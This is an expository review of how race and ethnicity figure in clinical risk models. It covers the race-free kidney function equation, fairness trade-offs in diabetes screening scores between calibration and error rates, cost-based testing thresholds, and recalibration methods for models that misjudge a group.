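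The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force in July 2020. It considered both accuracy, judged against measured GFR, and the consequences for patient care, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. The task force recommended that all US laboratories switch immediately to a new equation, fitted in 2021 without race. By late October 2022, 70% of recent laboratory reports in a database of 167 million patients used the new equation, according to *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, which opposes the change.

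#### Errors in each group

The old equations tended to overestimate kidney function in Black people. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a review that compared estimates with measured GFR, found average overestimates of up to 9.6 units. In one study, deleting the race term from the 2009 equation without refitting the equation produced an underestimate of 12.3 units. The refitted 2021 equation tends to underestimate kidney function in Black people and slightly overestimate it in others, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes.

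The errors have opposite signs for the same reason that a race-unaware diabetes score can overestimate one group's risk and underestimate another's. Suppose that, at a given creatinine level, the true GFR averages 68 in Black people and 60 in everyone else. If 31% of the development sample is Black, as in the data for the 2009 equation, a formula without race will give everyone the sample average of about 62.5, which is 5.5 too low for Black people and 2.5 too high for the others. How the error is divided depends on the make-up of the sample. If the sample were 13% Black, like the US population, the formula would give about 61, and the error for Black people would grow to 7.

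The critics mainly object to the 2021 equation's calibration. Under the 2009 equation, an estimate of 75 corresponded to almost the same measured GFR in Black and non-Black people, but under the 2021 equation it does not. However, average accuracy does not measure the harm that errors do, and an overestimate that delays a transplant may be worse than an underestimate that leads to an earlier referral.

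#### Diagnosis, treatment and transplants

*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* examines how the new equation affects diagnosis in the HELIUS study in Amsterdam. African Surinamese and Ghanaian participants had estimated kidney function 3 to 5 units higher than participants without African ancestry under the 2009 equation, but 9 to 10 units lower without the race term. Recorded kidney disease became more common in the two African-origin groups and less common in the others. The two equations still classified about 99% of participants the same way, because most people's kidney function is far from the cut-off. The study compared two estimates, so it does not show which diagnoses were correct.

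A lower estimate of kidney function can also restrict treatment, because doctors reduce the dose of some drugs when the kidneys work poorly. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation of ten cancer drugs in 340 Black patients. Removing the race term from the 2009 equation raised the number who would be ineligible or need a lower dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. The refitted 2021 equation would probably have a smaller effect.

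For transplants, the US organ network required race-free estimates of kidney function for new registrations from mid-2022. The rule did not at first help Black patients already on the list, so the network later told transplant centres to recalculate their waiting time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports the results for 274 eligible Black patients at one centre. Of these, 109 received extra waiting time, with a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. Another 104 received none because the centre could not find the old laboratory results it needed. The remaining 61 had already received a transplant, left the list or died.

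The correction reached only about half of the patients still waiting. The rest lost out because of missing records, although the new formula would have treated them the same way. A corrected diabetes score would have the same problem if it relied on past test results, since people with little access to care have the fewest results.

### Where diabetes differs

Blood levels of creatinine and HbA1c can differ between groups for reasons other than disease. Researchers can measure GFR directly to determine how much of the average difference in creatinine reflects kidney function. Diabetes has no equivalent, universally accepted reference test, so a reviewer who finds that a score underestimates risk in one group has to check whether the gap persists with another diabetes test.

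Most people who have a heart attack or stroke go to hospital, even if they never otherwise see a doctor, so medical records probably miss a smaller share of heart attacks and strokes than of diabetes cases.

The main change to the heart and kidney equations was to remove race. Doing the same would have little effect on diabetes tools such as the PRT and Framingham, which already make little or no use of it.

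## Unequal error rates and the cost of wrong predictions

When two groups differ in their risk of diabetes, even a perfectly calibrated score usually misses a larger share of cases in the lower-risk group and raises more false alarms in the higher-risk one. Researchers have proved that a calibrated score cannot avoid this kind of imbalance unless it predicts perfectly, so a gap in error rates does not by itself show that a screening tool is unfair. The harm depends on the consequences of wrong advice for the people who get it. In US survey data, leaving race out of a diabetes model did little harm on average, because most of the wrong advice went to people for whom the benefit of a blood test roughly equaled its cost. Leaving race out would harm minority groups about ten times as much if only half of adults could be tested.

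### Two groups and one accurate score

This table shows two invented groups of 100 adults each. The score gives each adult a diabetes risk of 2%, 10% or 30% and is perfectly calibrated in both groups. A clinic tests everyone with a score of 10% or more. The false-positive rate is the share of people without diabetes whom the clinic tests, or 100% minus specificity.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
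| People at 2% risk | 70 | 40 |
| People at 10% risk | 20 | 35 |
| People at 30% risk | 10 | 25 |
| People with diabetes | 6.4 | 11.8 |
| People tested | 30 | 60 |
| Cases found | 5 | 11 |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 93% |
| People without diabetes who have a test | 25 of 93.6 | 49 of 88.2 |
| False-positive rate | 27% | 56% |

The clinic gives the same advice to everyone with the same risk, but it misses 22% of cases in Group A and 7% in Group B. This happens because a larger share of Group A's cases occur among people at 2% risk, none of whom are tested.

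The clinic could equalise sensitivity only by treating people at the same risk differently depending on their group. To lower Group B's sensitivity to 78%, it would have to turn away about 18 of the 35 people in Group B at 10% risk, while still testing everyone at that risk in Group A. To raise Group A's sensitivity to 93%, it would have to test about 48 of its people at 2% risk to find about one more case, while testing nobody at that risk in Group B.

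Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found the same pattern in national data from NHANES when they estimated diabetes risk from age, BMI and race. The estimated risk was above 1.5% for 76% of White adults, 88% of Black adults, 90% of Hispanic adults and 93% of Asian adults. Testing everyone above that threshold would miss 1.7% of White adults with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian adults with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9% for White adults and 2.5% for Asian adults would make both figures 0.7%, but an Asian adult with a 2% risk would then go untested while a White adult with a 1% risk was tested. Testing an equal share of each group would require almost the same thresholds. Either policy would harm people in both groups by giving some White adults tests that weren't worthwhile for them and denying some Asian adults worthwhile tests.

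### Why no score can equalise everything

The mathematical results came out of a dispute about COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk rating. The developer replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

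Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions that a fair score might have to meet. In terms of diabetes, they are:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People without diabetes have the same average score in each group.
- People with diabetes have the same average score in each group.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" proves that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same rate of disease. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that people with the disease have the same average score in every group, and that people without the disease do too. The score in an invented clinic fails the last two. People with diabetes have an average score of 17.6% in Group A and 22.2%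 in Group B, and people without it have averages of 5.6% and 10.4%.

A little algebra shows why. Let p be a group's rate of diabetes, x the average score of people without it and y the average score of people with it. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals its rate of diabetes:

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

This rearranges to

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If two groups have the same x and y, the left side is the same for both, so p must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect score, where x is 0 and y is 1, so the left side is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have almost equal rates.

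Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for tools that simply flag people or don't. The error rates of any such tool obey

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

where PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 17% and a sensitivity of 80% in both groups. With 6.4% of Group A and 11.8% of Group B having diabetes, the false-positive rate must be 27% in Group A and 52% in Group B. In the COMPAS data, which covered 6,150 defendants in one Florida county, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a tool with the same PPV in both groups had to have unequal error rates.

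*Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) extends these results. It shows that when one group is increasingly overrepresented as scores rise, a calibrated model must differ between the groups on nearly every common measure, including sensitivity, specificity, PPV and the share of people it flags. Group B meets this condition, with 0.6 times as many people as Group A at 2% risk, 1.75 times as many at 10% and 2.5 times as many at 30%. Diabetes rates differ by race and income in the United States, so a calibrated screening score will have unequal error rates.

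### What a gap in error rates can hide

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates are a poor test of discrimination because they depend on how risk is distributed within each group as well as on how decision-makers treat people. A clinic's choice of threshold affects people whose risk is close to it, but sensitivity and specificity also count everyone far above and below it. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality.

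A biased score can appear fairer than an accurate one. Suppose the clinic's score halves every risk in Group B, so that people with a 10% risk get a score of 5% and people with a 30% risk get 15%. The clinic still tests everyone who scores at least 10%.

| | Group A, accurate score | Group B, accurate score | Group B, halved score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 30 | 60 | 25 |
| Cases found | 5 of 6.4 | 11 of 11.8 | 7.5 of 11.8 |
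| Sensitivity | 78% | 93% | 64% |
| False-positive rate | 27% | 56% | 20% |

The halved score misses more than a third of Group B's cases. But the gap in false-positive rates between the groups shrinks from 29 points to 7, and the gap in sensitivity stays at about 15 points but reverses direction, so an auditor who looked only at the size of the gaps would prefer the biased score.

With the same threshold for everyone, an accurate score should usually have higher sensitivity in the group where diabetes is more common. If sensitivity is lower there, the score may underestimate that group's risk or use inputs that predict diabetes poorly for its members.

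Calibration can also hide unfairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare the problem to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans based on neighbourhood. A bank could estimate risk from neighbourhood alone and ignore each applicant's income. Its estimates could be correct on average, but it would still refuse creditworthy applicants in poorer areas. In the diabetes example, a score that gave all 100 people in Group B the group's average risk of 11.8% would be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 12%, the clinic would test none of them, including the 25 people with a 30% risk.

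Comparing error rates is a better test when there is no reason to expect a task to be harder in one group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of speech recognition software that made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with White speakers. Differences in underlying risk can explain much of a gap in error rates for diabetes screening, but not the gap in speech recognition.

### When a blood test is worth having

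To judge how much a wrong prediction matters, researchers need to put a value on the advice that follows from it. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, did this for diabetes. They set the cost of a test at 1, which covers the price of the test and the patient's time and trouble. Finding a case is worth r, the net benefit of earlier treatment. For a person whose risk of diabetes is p, the expected value of a test is

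p × r − 1

The test is worth having if this is above zero, which means p is greater than 1/r. When p is exactly 1/r, having the test and skipping it are equally good for the person. Coots and colleagues call this the point of indifference.

They chose an r of 70, meaning that finding a case is worth 70 times the cost of a test. They assumed that a test costs $100 in total, so finding a case is worth $7,000. The resulting threshold is 1/70, or about 1.4%, close to the 1.5% they infer from current guidelines and from Aggarwal and colleagues' work on equivalent BMI thresholds.

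| True risk of diabetes | Expected value of a test |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | −$65 |
| 1% | −$30 |
| 1.4% | about $0 |
| 2% | $40 |
| 5% | $250 |
| 10% | $600 |

Under this approach, an error in a predicted risk matters only if it moves someone across the threshold. An adult with a true risk of 10% and a predicted risk of 5% still gets the right advice.

### The cost of leaving race out of a diabetes model

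Coots and colleagues used the same NHANES sample as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues to compare a model that used only age and BMI with one that also used race and ethnicity.

The race-unaware model was poorly calibrated within groups. About 2% of Asian adults with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes, and about a million Asian Americans have a predicted risk at that level. The model also underestimated risk for Black and Hispanic adults. It overestimated risk for White adults with a predicted risk of 2%, whose true rate was just under 1.5%. Adding waist size, family history, income, insurance, food security and several other inputs did not remove the error. The race-aware model's predictions were close to the observed rates in every group.

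Most people would nevertheless get the same advice from both models.

| | Same advice from both models | Average gain per person from the race-aware model | Average gain per person whose advice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian adults | 84% | $7.77 | about $49 |
| White adults | 93% | $1.60 | about $23 |
| Hispanic adults | 96% | near zero | near zero |
| Black adults | 97% | near zero | near zero |

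The average gain across all adults was about $1.50. The last column, which is not in the paper, is each average gain divided by the share of people whose advice changes.

The gains are small partly because few people have a risk near the threshold, and partly because testing and not testing have similar value for those who do. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe two hypothetical patients who illustrate the second reason. A model without race predicts a 1.15% risk for a 30-year-old Asian adult with a BMI of 21.5, whose true risk is about 2%. The model wrongly advises against a test, at an expected cost of $40 to this person. It predicts a 1.9% risk for a 40-year-old White adult with a BMI of 20.5, whose true risk is 1.3%, and wrongly recommends a test, at an expected cost of $9.

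An average gain of $7.77 can still represent a substantial number of cases. If every change in advice is towards testing, the figures for Asian adults imply that the race-aware model would recommend about 1,600 more tests per 10,000 people and reach about 34 more people with diabetes. Those 34 people benefit greatly, but the cost of the other tests offsets most of that benefit in the average. Small gains also add up across a population. If 200 million adults gained $1.50 each, the total would be $300 million.

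Coots and colleagues conclude that the clinical benefit may not justify using race in the model if there are strong reasons against it, such as a loss of trust in doctors. That conclusion is reasonable for Black and Hispanic adults, whose gains were close to zero, but weaker for Asian adults, because one in six would get different advice if race were used.

### When tests or treatment are scarce

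The 1.4% threshold applies when everyone who would benefit from a test can get one. If there are too few tests, clinics have to choose among people who would all benefit, and the threshold rises. Coots and colleagues considered a case in which only the riskiest half of Americans could be tested, which raises the threshold to about 6%. The gain to racial minorities from a race-aware model would then be about ten times as large.

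Wrong predictions cost more near the new threshold, because a test is worth $320 to someone with a 6% risk and people are no longer indifferent to missing one. If a race-unaware model gives the last available test to a White adult with a true risk of 5% instead of an Asian adult with a true risk of 8%, the mistake costs $210, because the test is worth $250 to the White adult and would have been worth $460 to the Asian adult. Such mistakes also affect more people, because many more adults have a risk near 6% than near 1.4%.

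In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) argue that concerns about fairness apply specifically to "polar" decisions, in which one outcome is generally more desirable than the other, such as allocating scarce care among patients who could all benefit. When a prediction only helps a doctor weigh one patient's benefits and harms, the patient simply needs an accurate estimate.

Blood tests for diabetes are not scarce in the United States, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider it feasible to offer them to every adult. Appointments and places on diabetes prevention programmes are harder to expand. A screening tool can also, in effect, ration tests when there is no shortage. The PRT's cut-off of 5 points flags only about half of adults, the same share as in the scarcity example. The comparison is loose because the PRT is designed to detect prediabetes as well as diabetes, but its errors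 may affect people who would lose much more than those with a risk near 1.4%.

### How the result depends on its assumptions

Coots and colleagues assume that finding a case is worth the same for everyone and that every test costs the same. They report similar results across a wide range of values for r, but they change r for everyone at once. If r differs between people, so does the threshold, as these invented cases show.

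| | Expected benefit of finding a case | Cost of a test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard assumptions | $7,000 | $100 | 1.4% |
| Early diagnosis is worth twice as much | $14,000 | $100 | 0.7% |
| Only 60% of people with a positive test get treatment | $4,200 | $100 | 2.4% |
| Test means a lost shift at work | $7,000 | $200 | 2.9% |

The second row could apply to young adults, who have more years to develop complications. Black, Hispanic and Asian adults tend to develop diabetes earlier than White adults, so a single value for all ages may understate the benefit of testing these groups. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller analysis would account for the years of healthy life that treatment adds.

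The third and fourth rows are more likely to apply to people with poor access to care. Taken literally, the formula recommends fewer tests for people who get worse follow-up or lose wages to attend a clinic. That may be correct advice for one patient today, but it would be a poor basis for policy, because a health system can change both numbers by arranging treatment after a positive result or by offering tests at workplaces and pharmacies.

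Another problem is that Coots and colleagues, like Aggarwal and colleagues, appear to count diabetes that doctors have already diagnosed. By the earlier estimate, testing 35-year-old White adults with a BMI of 25 would find about one undiagnosed case per 570 tests. A guideline that recommends testing them therefore implies that finding a case is worth at least 570 tests, not 70.

Whether a model predicts all diabetes or only undiagnosed diabetes also affects the comparison between groups, because the share of cases that are undiagnosed is larger in some groups. If 1.4% of a group of White adults and 1.4% of a group of Asian adults have diabetes, and the national undiagnosed shares apply, about 1 in 570 of the White adults without a diagnosis has the disease, compared with about 1 in 260 of the Asian adults. A race-aware model of all diabetes would give both groups the same priority for testing.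 Its threshold would still be too strict for Asian adults relative to White adults, so the true cost of using the wrong model could be higher than $7.77 per person.

### Heart disease and cancer

*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to three other diseases but measured gains in a different unit, the benefit of correctly treating or detecting one case. A gain of 2 per 10,000 people is therefore worth as much as correctly treating or detecting two more cases with no added downside.

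| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | statins | preventive drugs | CT scan |
| Risk threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2.0% |
| Same advice with and without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Benefit of the race-unaware model, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra benefit from using race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

In the same unit, the $1.50 gain for diabetes is about 2 per 10,000, similar to the gain for heart disease. No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the three diseases. Black adults gained the most for heart disease, Asian adults for breast cancer and Hispanic adults for lung cancer. These gains for Asian and Hispanic adults arose because the race-unaware models overestimated their risk and recommended care they did not need.

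Using race again made a larger difference when treatment was scarce. If statins were limited to the roughly one-quarter of adults with a heart disease risk above 12%, using race would add about 80 per 10,000 to the benefit of 533 that Black patients would get from the race-unaware model.

The study is better evidence for the general principle than for the exact figures. The researchers averaged each race-aware model's predictions across racial groups instead of training new race-unaware models, and they treated the race-aware predictions as the truth. For heart disease, those predictions came from the 2013 equations, which tend to overestimate risk for Black men, so some of the apparent gain for Black patients may come from errors in the benchmark. The researchers did check whether the results depended on age, and found that the two kinds of model correctly selected people of almost identical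 ages.

### Judging fairness by what happens to patients

A gain from a better model does not show how large the health gap between groups was to begin with. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, proposed a measure that includes both:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × (TP − t / (1 − t) × FP) / N

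Here π is the group's rate of disease, N its size and t the threshold. TP and FP are the numbers of people with and without the disease whom the model selects for treatment. The effect of treatment is λ, which is 1 if it always works and 0 if it never does. A group free of the disease scores 1. If nobody is treated, a group scores 1 − π, so groups with higher disease rates start lower.

The researchers tested the measure on 477,558 UK Biobank participants, 94.3% of them White. The model predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, and doctors would offer a diet and exercise programme to anyone with a predicted risk above 15%. The researchers assumed, based on earlier trials, that the programme prevents 58% of cases.

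| Subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people | No programme | Model that uses ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other ethnicities | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The model helped every group, and the worst-off group most, but it closed only 48 points of the 421-point gap between White and Asian participants. A model without ethnicity gave Asian participants 32 points less benefit, a loss of more than half their gain. This relative loss is much larger than the one Coots and colleagues found for heart disease, so whether a loss counts as small depends on whether it is compared with the whole population's health or with the benefit the model could have achieved.

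The study also shows that a policy can narrow a gap without helping anyone. Offering the programme to a random 5% of people narrowed the gap between White and Asian participants, but only because the unnecessary treatment harmed White participants more.

A health system with limited capacity may have to choose between the greatest total benefit and the greatest benefit for the worst-off group. The researchers measured this trade-off for lung cancer scans, assuming that only 3% of people could have one. Across the best available policies, total benefit varied by 0.8 per 10,000 people, while the benefit to the most deprived fifth of the population varied by 4.2. Giving priority to deprived people therefore reduced total benefit only slightly.

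Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, give an example in which error rates and patient outcomes lead to different conclusions. UTICalc, a calculator, helps doctors decide whether to take a urine sample by catheter from a feverish child under two. Its first version used race as an input. A 2022 version replaced race with the child's history of urinary infections and how long the fever has lasted. Both versions recommend a catheter at a 2% risk of urinary infection.

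Removing race from the model narrowed the gap in sensitivity between Black children and others from 0.44 to 0.14. The researchers then built a decision tree, which sets out each choice, its possible results and their probabilities, and gives each final outcome a value. The average value was 0.950 with both versions of the model. Without race, 27 of 112 Black children gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one, but the changes made no significant difference to either group's expected outcomes.

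The finding is a useful warning against relying on error rates alone, but weak evidence that the change did not matter. The values came only from medical bills, such as $900 or $1,300 for an emergency visit, and left out the pain of a catheter and any lasting harm from a missed infection. The researchers also set the values so that doctors would be indifferent at a risk of 2%, which makes changes near that threshold look unimportant by design. The sample was also small.

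Anderson and colleagues also criticise net benefit, the measure that Coots and Benitez-Aurioles use. Because it adds up gains and losses in proportion, it cannot represent a patient who fears a missed diagnosis far more than the average harm would justify. A decision tree can, but the result then depends on whose fears and preferences the researchers use.

### The case for equal error rates

Some philosophers hold that fairness requires equal error rates, whatever their effect on average outcomes. They argue from the position of the person who suffers the error. In the invented clinic, someone with diabetes has a 22% chance of going untested in Group A and a 7% chance in Group B. Group A's better overall health is little comfort to a person in it whose diabetes is missed. Similarly, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, people without the condition in a higher-scoring group have done nothing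 to deserve their higher scores.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues more moderately that calibration bears on what to believe about a person with a given score, while fairness is mainly about how to act. Hellman therefore looks at how a tool balances its two kinds of error. It would be plainly unfair if juries could convict Black defendants on weaker evidence than White defendants, and one sign of this would be a different ratio of false positives to false negatives for each group. In the invented clinic, the false-positive rate is 1.2 times the rate of missed cases in Group A and 8.2 times in Group B.

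Hellman concedes that differences in underlying risk can produce unequal ratios even when everyone faces the same standard of evidence, as they do in this clinic. An unequal ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness but doesn't prove it. It may indicate that the data are biased or that the tool adds to an earlier injustice. In diabetes, for example, a group's recorded rate may be low because doctors rarely test its members. Hellman's preferred remedy is a more accurate tool, which would reduce both kinds of error.

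*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against treating equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness, a view that would remove the supposed conflict with calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, questions calibration instead, observing that people do not usually regard a lack of it as unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring. Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on the context, so an example from one field cannot settle the question for another.

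A false positive from a diabetes questionnaire leads to a blood test, which is much less serious than the longer time in jail that a false positive from COMPAS can contribute to. The burden of unequal errors also falls differently in diabetes screening than with COMPAS. If a diabetes score is accurate and the threshold is the same for everyone, sensitivity is higher in the higher-risk minority groups, and equalising it would mean testing fewer people in those groups or more low-risk White adults.

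Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that someone could value equal treatment for its own sake, but ask them to acknowledge the harm to patients. They also found that people care about more than total benefit. In a survey of 144 Americans about free rides to court, only 19% chose the policy that would get the most people there. The most popular choice divided the rides between Black and White residents in proportion to their numbers. The survey was small and not about health care, but it suggests that the public might accept slightly fewer diagnoses overall in return for a more even distribution of tests.

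## Ways to correct a model that misjudges a group

When a model misjudges a group, developers can adjust its predictions, give it more information or retrain it. Recalibration, the smallest change, usually brings a group's average predicted risk into line with its observed rate. It needs enough cases from that group, and it does not help the model tell high-risk members from low-risk ones. England's national diabetes score uses ethnicity as an input, which has a large effect on predicted risk. Training methods that build fairness into the model have produced small gains in emergency care, with little loss of overall accuracy. All these remedies treat the recorded outcome as correct, so if doctors miss cases in a group, developers first need a more accurate measure of the outcome.

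### Recalibration

Recalibration passes a model's predictions through a short formula:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

p is the original prediction, p′ is the corrected one, and logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Changing a raises or lowers everyone's risk, and changing b widens or narrows the differences between people's risks. Researchers find a and b by fitting a logistic regression to people whose outcomes they know, with the original log-odds as the only input.

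Suppose a model predicts a 6% risk for a typical member of a group, but 8% of such people develop diabetes. The predicted odds are 0.06/0.94, or 0.064, and the observed odds are 0.08/0.92, or 0.087. The correction therefore multiplies everyone's odds by about 1.36, so a is 0.31 and b is 1. If the predictors are also weaker in this group than the model assumes, b is below 1 and the correction no longer multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount.

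| Original prediction | Corrected, b = 1 | Corrected, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 6% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 13.1% | 10.8% |
| 30% | 36.9% | 21.4% |

Both versions raise a 6% prediction to 8%, but one raises a 30% prediction and the other lowers it. A clinic needs individual outcomes, not just the group's overall rate, to tell which version is right.

Neither version changes how the model ranks people, so the AUC within the group stays the same. Fortuin‐de Smidt and colleagues recalibrated the five diabetes models that had mostly underestimated risk in their Ghanaian, Black South African and Swedish cohorts. Afterwards, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was at most 2.3 percentage points in the Ghanaian and Swedish cohorts and 3.4 points in the South African one, but the AUCs were as low as before.

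Before correction, the calibration slopes in the two African cohorts ranged from 0.23 to 0.62, so the models greatly exaggerated the differences in risk between people. The African Diabetes Risk Model had a slope of 0.58 among Ghanaians, which means that a person with ten times another's predicted odds of diabetes really had about four times the odds. The researchers seem to have fitted and checked the correction on the same people, which makes it look better than it would in new patients.

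Not every recalibration method works. Chin and colleagues compared predictions before and after recalibration with the observed rate in a Singapore cohort, where 7.8% of 1,401 people developed diabetes.

| Average predicted risk | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| ARIC | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| San Antonio | 13.5% | 11.2% |
| Framingham | 2.0% | 16.9% |

The correction turned the Framingham model's large underestimate into a large overestimate. Fitting the model's intercept to the cohort's own outcomes would have made the average predicted risk match the observed rate, so the researchers probably used an older method, which uses local averages for the risk factors and the disease rate. That method assumes that each risk factor has the same effect in both populations.

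A correction that works in one population may fail in a similar one. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* recalibrated the 2013 US heart disease equations for Singapore. This improved predictions for each sex and ethnic group in one cohort, but in another the recalibrated equations still misjudged risk for Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women.

The number of cases in the group limits how precise the correction can be. For a fairly rare disease, the margin of error on the odds multiplier is a factor of roughly e^(±2/√n), where n is the number of cases. With 400 cases, the estimate is likely to be within about 10% of the truth. The recent national sample that Hu and colleagues studied included 17 Asian adults with undiagnosed diabetes. With that few cases, the estimate could easily be 40% too low or 60% too high, and a correction that uncertain might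 do more harm than the original error.

Developers can make better use of limited data by concentrating on the predictions that affect decisions. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that gives extra weight to people whose risk is near the treatment threshold. If a diabetes test is worth having at a risk of 1.4% or more, mistaking a 1% risk for 2% changes the advice a person gets, but mistaking 20% for 30% does not.

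### When an average correction does not help

Recalibrating a model to a whole population can leave a minority worse off. In an invented example, a model predicts a 6% risk for everyone, but the true rate is 5% in the majority, who make up 80% of the population, and 8% in the minority. Recalibration would lower every prediction to the overall rate of 5.6%, so the model would underestimate the minority's risk even more.

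| | Observed rate | Original prediction (ratio) | After one correction for everyone (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 5.0% | 6.0% (1.20) | 5.6% (1.12) |
| Minority | 8.0% | 6.0% (0.75) | 5.6% (0.70) |
| Whole population | 5.6% | 6.0% (1.07) | 5.6% (1.00) |

The overall expected-to-observed ratio is now perfect. The minority's risk, which the model already underestimated by a quarter, is now 30% too low.

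Casacchia, Lenoir and colleagues (2024), in *Development, validation and recalibration of a prediction model for prediabetes*, applied this kind of correction to a model that estimates an adult's chance of having an HbA1c of 5.7% or more. The model uses eight items from a medical record, including race. It was developed on 22,635 patients in North Carolina and tested on 2,348 NHANES participants, where its AUC was 0.787. Recalibration cut the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 2 percentage points to 0.4, but this was measured on the same participants used to recalibrate the model.

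The main article reports calibration only for the whole sample, so it does not show whether the correction helped Black, Hispanic or Asian adults. The sample was hardly big enough to break down by group. The researchers calculated that a reliable test needed at least 664 people with prediabetes, and they had 706, of whom 247 were Black, 216 were White and 243 were in a category called "other".

The "other" category is another reason to doubt that a single correction for everyone is enough. It made up 8% of the patients with prediabetes in the hospital data but 34% in the survey sample, and its ethnic make-up probably differs between the two as well. The model's weight for "other" comes from the North Carolina patients, and a single correction doesn't change it.

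A separate correction for each group would avoid the problem in the table, but it can hide the reason for the error. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticises researchers who adjust a model without asking why it was wrong. In its example, a Framingham heart disease model overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers replaced the averages in the formula with those of the new populations but did not discuss the cause. Another team did the same for Indigenous Australians, whose risk the model had underestimated.

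The right way to correct a diabetes model depends on the cause of its error. If a group's true risk is higher than other groups' at the same age and weight, recalibration is the right remedy. If many of its members have undiagnosed high blood pressure, measuring blood pressure would help more, because recalibration would raise the predicted risk of everyone in the group equally without identifying those who have high blood pressure. If doctors rarely test the group for diabetes, their records miss cases, and recalibrating to those records would lower predictions that were correct.

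### Group-specific thresholds

A clinic can leave the predictions alone and change the cut-off for one group. If the model understates a group's odds by a factor of 1.36, testing its members from a predicted risk of 6% reaches those whose true risk is 8% or more. For that one testing decision, lowering the cut-off has the same effect as recalibrating the model. This method suits paper questionnaires that give points instead of probabilities. The PRT already makes a similar adjustment by giving Asian Americans more points at lower body weights.

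If a health system corrects for a model's errors by setting a separate threshold for a group, patients and doctors still see the wrong risk estimate. If the system later changes its general threshold from 8% to 5%, it also has to recalculate the group's threshold. Once the score is well calibrated in every group, separate thresholds are no longer needed to correct it.

Screening rules based on BMI need a separate threshold for each group because BMI is not a probability and cannot be recalibrated. *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk* used linked records from English general practices and hospitals to estimate the BMI at which Black, South Asian, Chinese and Arab adults develop diabetes as often as White adults with a BMI of 30. It followed people over time, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues used existing cases in US survey data, where a high rate can reflect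 longer survival with the disease as well as more new cases.

### Multicalibration

Correcting groups one at a time becomes difficult when they overlap. A person can be Hispanic, uninsured and over 60, and a correction for one of these groups disturbs the others. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a standard called multicalibration. Predictions must match observed rates in every group on a list, and within each band of predicted risk in each group. The groups can overlap. The algorithm works as follows:

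1. Choose the groups, the largest acceptable error (such as 1 percentage point) and the smallest number of people worth checking.
2. Divide the predictions into bands, such as 0–2% and 2–4%.
3. For each group and band with enough people, compare the average prediction with the observed rate.
4. If they differ by more than the acceptable error, add the difference to the prediction of everyone in that group and band.
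5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a full pass finds no error that is too large.

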